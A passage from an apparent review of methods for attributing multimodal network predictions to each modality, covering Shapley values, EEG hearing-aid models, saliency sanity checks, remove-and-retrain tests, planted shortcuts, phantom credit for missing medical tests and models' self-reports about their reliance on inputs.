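With all inputs present, Lluna outperformed simple concatenation of the features on all eight tasks and attention-based fusion on seven. On the eighth, predicting which patients would develop dementia, Lluna scored 88.0 percent and attention-based fusion scored 89.8 percent. These comparisons slightly favour Lluna, because Bai and colleagues selected the trained version of every network by its performance with missing inputs. When some inputs were missing, Lluna had the best average performance on every task.

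They then calculated exact Shapley values for one trained version of Lluna, using the log-probability of the correct answer as the payoff. On WorldSense, a set of questions about videos, subtitles contributed −0.007 nats on average. A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, so this is equivalent to multiplying the probability of the correct answer by 0.993. But subtitles had positive interactions of about 0.029 nats with both sound and video, so they contributed slightly more when another modality was present.

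The average hides large differences between questions in how much the subtitles contributed. Their median contribution was positive, at 0.035 nats, and they contributed the most of the three modalities on 53 percent of questions. They must have substantially lowered the probability of the correct answer on some of the others. The interactions were also less consistent than their averages suggest. Their median was 0.003 nats, and they were positive on only 52 percent of questions.

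Lluna was also bad at this task. Averaged over five training runs, it answered 33.0 percent of questions correctly with all three modalities and 36.2 percent without the subtitles. The questions have three or four options, so guessing would get between 25 and 33 percent right. The Shapley values may describe this network accurately, but they are weak evidence of how useful subtitles are for understanding videos.

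Even in Lluna, removing a modality changes more than the content the model receives. Lluna also receives a signal showing which modalities are present, and when the subtitles are removed, it may respond to that signal as well as to their loss. The Shapley formula also requires the model's output with no modalities. Training never covers that case, so Bai and colleagues assume that all answers are equally probable.

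### Rewarding each modality's contribution

If developers can measure a modality's contribution, they can try to increase it. *MERIT* (Alavi and Williamson, 2026) does this for a hearing aid meant to amplify the person a listener is attending to. Its network chooses that person from four people talking at once. It uses the listener's EEG (a recording of electrical brain activity), gaze and head motion, as well as movement in the scene and the part of the scene the listener is looking at. All but the EEG mainly show where the listener is facing, which can be misleading when someone listens to one person while looking at another.

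A network's accuracy can hide the fact that it doesn't use the EEG at all. An existing network, which received only the EEG and the four voices, chose the right voice 49.9 percent of the time, but shuffling the EEG between recordings never changed its choice. It had learned to recognise the right voice from traces left by the way the recordings had been prepared.

MERIT prevents this shortcut in two ways. It adjusts the four voices so that they contain the same set of loudness values in a different order, and it compares the EEG with each voice through a correlation over time:

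match = correlation of (EEG features − their average over time) with the speech features

If the EEG encoder returns the same values for every input, the difference is zero and all four voices get the same score, so this part of the network can do no better than chance.

Alavi and Williamson also added a training term that rewarded the network when shuffling or removing any one input lowered the correct voice's score. Some versions also left out inputs at random during training. The table shows accuracy in percent and Shapley credit in percentage points of accuracy, with absent inputs shuffled.

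| Inputs and training | Accuracy | EEG credit | Credit for viewed part of scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG only | 69.2 | 39.7 | none |
| All five | 81.7 | 22.2 | 28.7 |
| All five, with reward | 82.4 | 21.7 | 26.8 |
| All five, random removal | 80.9 | 22.3 | 26.6 |
| All five, random removal and reward | 78.8 | 16.0 | 27.6 |

The reward did not increase the EEG's credit, and it reduced that credit when used with random removal, so Alavi and Williamson dropped the reward. They suggest that the failure makes the measurement more trustworthy, because training could not inflate it. But the reward applied to all five inputs, so it did not favour the EEG in particular.

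MERIT instead saves the version of the network with the best combination of total contribution and credit for its weakest input. In an earlier experiment, this rule raised the EEG's credit only from 10.4 to 11.8 points. In the final network, the weakest input was head motion, so the rule doesn't directly protect the EEG either.

MERIT was 81.7 percent accurate for familiar listeners and 74.4 percent for new ones, compared with 69.8 and 67.4 percent for the best multimodal results published with the dataset. The training procedures differed, so MERIT's design may not explain the whole gain. With EEG alone, MERIT was slightly less accurate for new listeners, at 60.0 percent against 61.9 percent.

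The fall in EEG credit does not by itself support Alavi and Williamson's conclusion that the other inputs let the network rely on the brain less. Suppose EEG and gaze each raise accuracy by 40 points alone, and also by 40 together. The EEG's credit is 40 when it is the only input and falls to 20 when gaze is added, even if the network could still gain all 40 points from the EEG when gaze is useless. The accuracy of the full network with only the EEG intact would settle the question, and the Shapley calculation already requires that number.

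### Visible weights on hidden encoders

Weights in such networks need not have a unique meaning, even when the network computes with them directly. Suppose two experts return 5 and 0 and have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The score is 4, but outputs of 8 and 0 with equal weights of 0.5 give the same score. Multiplying each weight by its expert's output removes the ambiguity, because the contributions are 4 and 0 in both cases.

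The contributions can still be ambiguous. A network with one feature for the voice and one for the voice-face pair can reproduce VOICE-ONLY by putting all 4 points in the voice feature, all 4 in the pair feature, or 2 in each. If voice and face always match, the points can also move between the voice and face features without changing any prediction on real data. Training the network several times from different starting weights would show how stable the split is.

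Designers can remove the first ambiguity by requiring the pair term to average zero over all faces for each voice, and over all voices for each face. EMAP uses the same condition to separate the interaction from the rest of a score. Neither Multimodal Routing nor I2MoE enforces it.

No rule for the fusion step can show which features the encoders responded to, and a modality's name can be misleading about what those features are. Alavi and Williamson cite earlier work on networks that seemed to detect from EEG which direction a listener was attending to, but owed most of their accuracy to eye movements, which also leave traces in the EEG. Even with a perfectly readable fusion step, the predictions would have been attributed to brain activity because the modality was EEG.

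Rudin's argument therefore supports these designs only in part. When the fusion step is a true sum, how the network combined its modality scores needs no separate explanation. But explaining how it computed those scores still requires a post hoc method, with the risk of error that Rudin wanted to avoid.

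## Can an attribution be checked against what the model does?

We could check every measure on the toy classifiers because we knew their rules, but we don't know the rules a trained network follows. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we knew what was important to a model, we would not need to estimate it. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to check attributions, including simple tests that a bad method should fail and networks in which they control what the model relies on.

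### Random weights

An explanation should at least depend on the model it explains. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones. Gradient maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network, stayed almost the same. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using a model.

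Once the layers nearest the output were randomized, the pixel ranking from signed integrated gradients was unrelated to the original, but the ranking that ignored the signs stayed similar and the maps still showed the outline of a bird. Measures that drop the signs, as MM-SHAP does, may therefore fail to reflect changes in the model.

The test can reject a method but can't show that one is right. A method that gave each modality credit in proportion to one arbitrary weight would pass, because its output would change with the weights. The result can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation also passed on that task.

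### Removing features and retraining

A stricter test removes the highest-ranked features and measures how far accuracy falls. The usual objection is that accuracy may fall because the network has never seen such damaged inputs. Hooker and colleagues tested this by replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A trained network's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 percent, but a new network trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.5 percent. Most of the original fall therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs rather than the lost information.

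The remove and retrain (ROAR) method trains new networks after each removal of pixels. By this test, gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than a random ranking of pixels. Two methods that combine the gradients of many noisy copies of a picture did much better.

However, retraining changes the model under test. Suppose voice and face always match, and VOICE-ONLY uses only the voice. We therefore remove the voice and retrain. The new classifier learns to use the face instead and is still always right, so the voice seems not to matter. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different one and that accuracy may not fall until all redundant features are gone.

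The test can also give a high score to an explanation that does not depend on the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* with an example, adapted here to the call centre. Suppose only the voice carries information about anger, but a badly trained network uses the face. A correct explanation identifies the face, but removing the face does not reduce a retrained network's accuracy. A rule that always selects the voice, regardless of the network, therefore gets a better score.

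Song and colleagues found a similar effect in real images. Blurring an attribution map can't add information about the model, but two ways of blurring improved the ROAR score in 74 and 76 of 81 comparisons. With a blurred map, ROAR removes connected regions, which destroys more information than removing scattered pixels. On bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left 71 percent accuracy after retraining, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left 28 percent. ROAR is therefore better at finding where the information is than at finding what a particular network used.

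### Planting the answer

Researchers can check attributions on a network they have trained to rely on a known feature. Adding a useful feature to the data isn't enough, because the network may not use it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) therefore reassigns the labels so that the original features no longer predict them well. A network can then reach high accuracy only by using the added feature, such as a watermark.

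*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to whole modalities. Each example pairs a picture of a coloured digit with a text record containing an independently chosen number. One classifier has to predict the digit in the picture, a second the number in the text, and a third both. The first two were 95.4 and 100 percent accurate, which they could not have achieved without using the modality that contained the answer.

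These classifiers test a new method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution. It searches for a realistic edit of the picture and the text that changes the prediction, whereas most methods in earlier sections replace an absent modality with a blank, an average or another example. An image generator generates changes to the picture, and a text generator writes new lines for the record. The search favours candidates that lower the probability of the original prediction. It accepts a candidate if the predicted class changes and stays changed after the image generator adds noise to the picture and removes it. It ranks accepted candidates by how close they are to the original, with the closest first.

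The method then runs the classifier on all four combinations of original and edited inputs and records the log-odds of the original prediction against all other classes. It splits this score into an image effect, a text effect and an interaction as InterSHAP does, but uses the edited inputs as the reference. The toy classifiers illustrate the effect of this change. Given an angry voice and an angry face, EITHER changes its prediction only if the voice and the face are both made calm, while BOTH changes its prediction if just one of them is.

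| Classifier | What the edit makes calm | Voice effect | Face effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EITHER | Voice and face | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| BOTH | Voice | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| BOTH | Face | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| BOTH | Voice and face | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| VOICE-ONLY | Voice | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If the search finds the smallest edit, BOTH can look exactly like VOICE-ONLY. Averaging over several edits would show that the face matters too, but the interaction would appear only if some edits changed both modalities. The method is therefore better at finding a dominant modality than at measuring how modalities work together.

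Hasić and colleagues tested it on 100 inputs for each of the two single-modality classifiers. The table shows the average percentage of attribution each method gave to the correct modality and the percentage of inputs for which it ranked that modality first.

| Method | Image share, image classifier | Image ranked first | Text share, text classifier | Text ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Modality Attribution | 87.7 | 100 | 88.5 | 100 |
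| InterSHAP | 91.2 | 100 | 91.9 | 100 |
| KernelSHAP | 63.1 | 99.7 | 48.4 | 40 |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0 | 28 | 64.6 | 97 |
| Gradient times input | 83.9 | 94.3 | 22.7 | 12 |

The last three methods each did well on one classifier and badly on the other, so a test on only one classifier would have been misleading. These three methods score many small pieces of the input and add up the scores for each modality, while the two successful methods treat each modality as a whole. This supports the earlier suspicion that the sums depend too much on how we divide the input.

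### Finding planted shortcuts

A second set of tests used shortcuts, cues that predict the label for the wrong reason. A small mark in the corner of a picture indicated the digit 0 in 2 percent of examples, and a line in the text indicated the digit in another 2 percent. In a set of chest X-rays with reports, 6 percent had a hospital marker that indicated an abnormal result. Hasić and colleagues kept only the test cases in which the classifier followed the shortcut despite contrary evidence.

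To detect these cases, they compared each input's three effects with those of a reference group and ranked inputs by how unusual they were. The probability that a shortcut case ranked as more unusual than a normal one (the AUROC) was 0.987 for the digits and 1.000 for the X-rays. InterSHAP scored 0.985 and 1.000, so the generated edits hardly improved detection. The edits were much better at showing where the shortcut was. On the digits, the edited region overlapped almost completely with the planted mark (0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.56 for the best competing method.

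The perfect score comes from at most 10 shortcut cases and 10 normal X-rays, so it is limited evidence. At the threshold where it had no false alarms, the method missed 26 percent of the text shortcuts. More importantly, it detects unusual reliance. If half of the X-rays had the hospital marker, relying on it would be normal and the method would probably not flag it. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts may go undetected and that legitimate cases can look unusual. Each explanation takes 45 to 71 seconds on one graphics processor.

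### Does success on planted cases carry over?

Hasić and colleagues also applied the method to a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, on 47 dermatology cases. The average share attributed to the text rose from 30 percent for the shortest case descriptions to 53 percent for the longest. They write that the method quantified this shift correctly, but nobody knows the right shares for this model. The share could have risen because longer descriptions contain more evidence or because they give the search more text to edit.

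There is good reason to doubt that success in planted tests carries over to such cases, because a planted cue is usually small and strong, and the researchers know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that verifiably relied on planted cues, then tested whether explanations revealed the cues to someone who didn't know about them. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes indicated reliance on a cue that the model did not use. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) found that some methods are more prone than others to such false positives.

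*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, but notes that researchers have no generally agreed way to compare explanation methods. *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses entirely artificial data and networks, concedes that its settings may look primitive and recommends them as a laboratory test before deployment. That seems the right use for planted cases. A method that fails when the answer is simple and known shouldn't be trusted on a natural case, but success mainly shows that it can detect the kind of reliance the researchers planted. A classifier that uses only the picture is also much easier to describe than one that relies almost equally on the picture and the text.

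### Credit for tests that nobody did

We can partly check an attribution on real data by hiding known data and later restoring it. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) did this with 307 patients who had mild cognitive impairment. A small transformer predicted whether they would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Kamalov hid every combination of four costly tests: an MRI scan, a PET scan for amyloid protein, a spinal fluid analysis and a genetic test. Demographic data and the results of memory and thinking tests always stayed available.

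Kamalov argues that a test that wasn't done should get no credit, because it can't be evidence about the patient. The study measured how much credit such tests still received, as a share of the absolute Shapley values of all six kinds of data. Kamalov calls this phantom attribution.

The credit an attribution gives to a filled-in value can depend on the reference input. Suppose amyloid readings are 10 in 70 percent of patients and 90 in the rest, for an average of 34. A model adds 30 percentage points to the risk if the reading is above 50. For a patient without a scan, the software fills in 34, so the model adds nothing. Compared with a random sample of patients, who get 9 extra points on average, the missing scan seems to lower the risk by 9 points. If the reference input is instead the average reading of 34, the filled-in value equals the reference and gets zero credit, although the model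 and its prediction are the same.

Kamalov found that the reference had the same effect in the real data. The table shows the average percentage of credit that went to hidden tests under five ways of handling them.

| Treatment of a missing test | Average patient as reference | Sample of patients as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the average | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| Fill in values predicted from the other data | 20.7 | 22.6 |
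| Fill in the average and add a "missing" flag | 11.8 | 11.7 |
| Use a learned placeholder | 19.7 | 13.5 |
| Leave the test out | 19.0 | 13.1 |

With the sample as the reference, the share ranged from 12 to 23 percent. It rose to between 28 and 45 percent when all four tests were missing. The five versions predicted about equally well, with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.90, so these differences could not be seen from accuracy.

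Even a test left out entirely gets credit, perhaps because the model infers what the missing scan would probably have shown. A patient with a poor memory is more likely to have amyloid, so the prediction without a scan is higher than the average prediction over scans from random patients. The Shapley calculation assigns that difference to the scan, although the information came from the memory test. Kamalov suggests that the absence of a test can itself be informative, since whether people in the wider study had a PET scan or a spinal fluid test depended on the study phase, the site and their consent. That explanation is less likely, because the models learned from patients with complete data, and for the placeholder and leave-out versions, training removed tests at random.

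### From attributions to written reports

Hospitals may have a language model turn the numbers into a report instead of showing them to doctors directly. Kamalov had three Qwen2.5 models and Claude Sonnet 5.5 write 51,200 such reports about 40 of the patients. When the prompt did not say which tests were missing, the Qwen models acknowledged a missing test 48 percent of the time. Naming the missing tests in the prompt raised this to 88 percent. The share of claims that cited a missing test as evidence also fell, from 2.1 to 0.1 percent.

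The prompt did not help with the question a doctor might care about most, which is whether doing the missing test would change the prediction. The hidden data made it possible to check answers to this question. Restoring the amyloid scan changed the predicted probability by at least 10 percentage points in 26 to 43 percent of cases, depending on how missing tests were handled. In free prose, the Qwen models' statements about this were right 27 to 39 percent of the time and Claude's 6 to 17 percent. The models had no basis for these statements, because the attributions do not show how a new result would change the prediction.

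A final version checked each statement against the restored data and returned mistakes for correction, up to three times. Accuracy rose to 69 percent for the Qwen models and 99.9 percent for Claude. The checker gave the models the reason for each rejection, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that they had learned to predict the effect of a test. It does show that software can give doctors reliable statements of this kind if it runs the predictor on possible results instead of relying on a language model alone.

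The checker was much worse at catching wrong claims about direction, such as a claim that a test had raised the risk when its credit was negative. Two other language models judged a sample of reports and found that 12 to 14 percent of the Qwen models' claims about direction contradicted the attributions, whether or not the checker was used. Claude made almost no such errors. In 3 percent of the reports on patients with complete data, the Qwen models also wrote that an available test was missing.

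Kamalov reports that a one-unit rise in phantom attribution, from 0 to 100 percent, doubled the odds that a claim cited a missing test as evidence, and calls reducing phantom attribution a prerequisite for faithful reports. But by the same estimate, a rise from 12 to 23 percent would increase the odds by only about 8 percent, so the wording of the prompt mattered far more.

### Asking the model about itself

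Researchers can also ask a model that answers in words what it relied on. Its reply is weak evidence on its own, since models sometimes describe images nobody gave them. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, therefore ask for statements they can test. They give a model one of two inputs and ask what it would answer if it also had the other. Then they supply the other input and compare the answers. They also give the model both inputs, ask what it would answer with each alone, and then remove one. A statement counts as right if it matches the model's behaviour, even if the model's answer is wrong.

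The study tested four Qwen3.5 models, four Gemma 4 models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 on four tasks. One task was to name a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. Two others presented the same mathematical problem as text and as a picture. The fourth asked questions about a driving scene, using six camera views divided into two sets of three. The table shows how often the models predicted that removing an input would change their answer and how often it did, as a median over the models and the two inputs.

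| Task | Predicted change (%) | Actual change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6 | 70.1 |
| Is a function even or odd? | 0.0 | 7.4 |
| Maximum flow through a network | 0.0 | 34.4 |
| Driving questions | 1.8 | 28.7 |

In 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and input, the model changed its answer more often than it predicted. In the other two, it never changed its answer. These rates give only a minimum for how often individual predictions were wrong. For example, a model that predicts a change in 10 percent of cases and changes its answer in 70 percent must be wrong in at least 60 percent.

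The models also explicitly labeled their input as enough or not enough to settle the question. When they labeled it as not enough to determine a film's genres, supplying the missing input changed the answer in a median of 78 percent of cases. But they had applied this label in only 14 percent of the cases where the answer changed, so its absence was weak evidence that the input was enough.

The models' statements about inputs they already had were also unreliable. On the film task, neither the summary nor the poster alone reproduced the answer given with both in 38 percent of cases, but the models' statements implied this in only 14 percent. On the network problems, their statements implied that either version alone would give the same answer in 88 percent of cases, but this was true in 55 percent.

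Part of the gap in the film results may come from the test. Adding or dropping a single genre counted as a change, although a looser rule still gave 62.9 percent. Asking the eight Qwen and Gemma models to describe their reliance also changed the film genres they predicted in a median of 60 percent of cases, even though the inputs stayed the same. When Javadov and colleagues used the same prompt before and after supplying the missing input, the answer still changed in 61 to 71 percent of cases. They acknowledge that some of these changes could be a response to receiving any new input, rather than to its content. Supplying the poster of an unrelated film would help to distinguish these effects.

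The predictions also depended on the prompt's wording. The prompt said that repeating the answer was expected if the missing input would add nothing. Without that sentence, two models' predicted rate of change on film genres rose from 10.3 to 32.0 percent, still well below the actual rate of about 69 percent.

In the driving task, human annotators marked which camera view contained the evidence. When a model's statement implied that only one set of cameras would have been enough, that set matched the annotation in 97 percent of cases. When the model's behaviour indicated a single set, that set matched in 87 percent. The models' statements may therefore be more accurate about where the evidence is than about what the models' answers depend on, although there were only 55 questions.

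Even a correct prediction by a model about its own answer would not prove that the model has access to how it computes that answer. It could infer that a drawing won't change its answer from the fact that the drawing and the text contain the same information. Javadov and colleagues make no claim about internal computation. In the ostrich experiment, editing a leg usually left the answer unchanged but still affected the late layers. In those cases, the prediction "my answer would stay the same" would pass the behavioural test without giving us any information about those layers.

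### What attributions can't guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines mathematically whether we can infer from a feature's credit how the model would respond to a change in that feature. Its theorem covers methods with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have. First, the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference inputs. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's credit depends only on that feature's function.

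Suppose two models, A and B, score a customer's anger from loudness alone, and loudness has a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 1. In model A, the score rises steadily from 0 to 2. In model B, it rises from 0 to 3 at a loudness of 0.5 and then falls to 2. Loudness gets a credit of 2 in both models, because the credit must equal the total difference in score between the reference and actual values. But if the customer speaks slightly more quietly, the score falls in A and rises in B, so we can't tell from the credit which way the score will move.

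The theorem generalises this example. It shows that no rule based on the credit alone is guaranteed to distinguish two kinds of local behaviour better than random guessing if two conditions hold. First, some reference inputs must lie outside the range of changes we are asking about. Second, the set of possible models must be able to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as reasonably large ReLU networks can. The result extends to groups of features, and therefore to whole modalities.

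This is a worst-case result, so attributions may still be informative about the networks that training usually produces, or about a small set of possibilities like the planted classifiers. It also doesn't apply to linear models, where the credit and the reference reveal the coefficient. Additive models can still have the problem, as models A and B do. The gradient is reliable for very small changes.

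Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tried to infer from the attributions whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and two other local methods did better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on the images, where each feature was a single pixel.

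One way to check an attribution is to state the question precisely and run the model on many changed inputs. Suppose we want to know whether changing ten pixels of a watermark by up to 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. If we know a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so getting this guarantee is practical for a small watermark but not for every pixel of a photograph.
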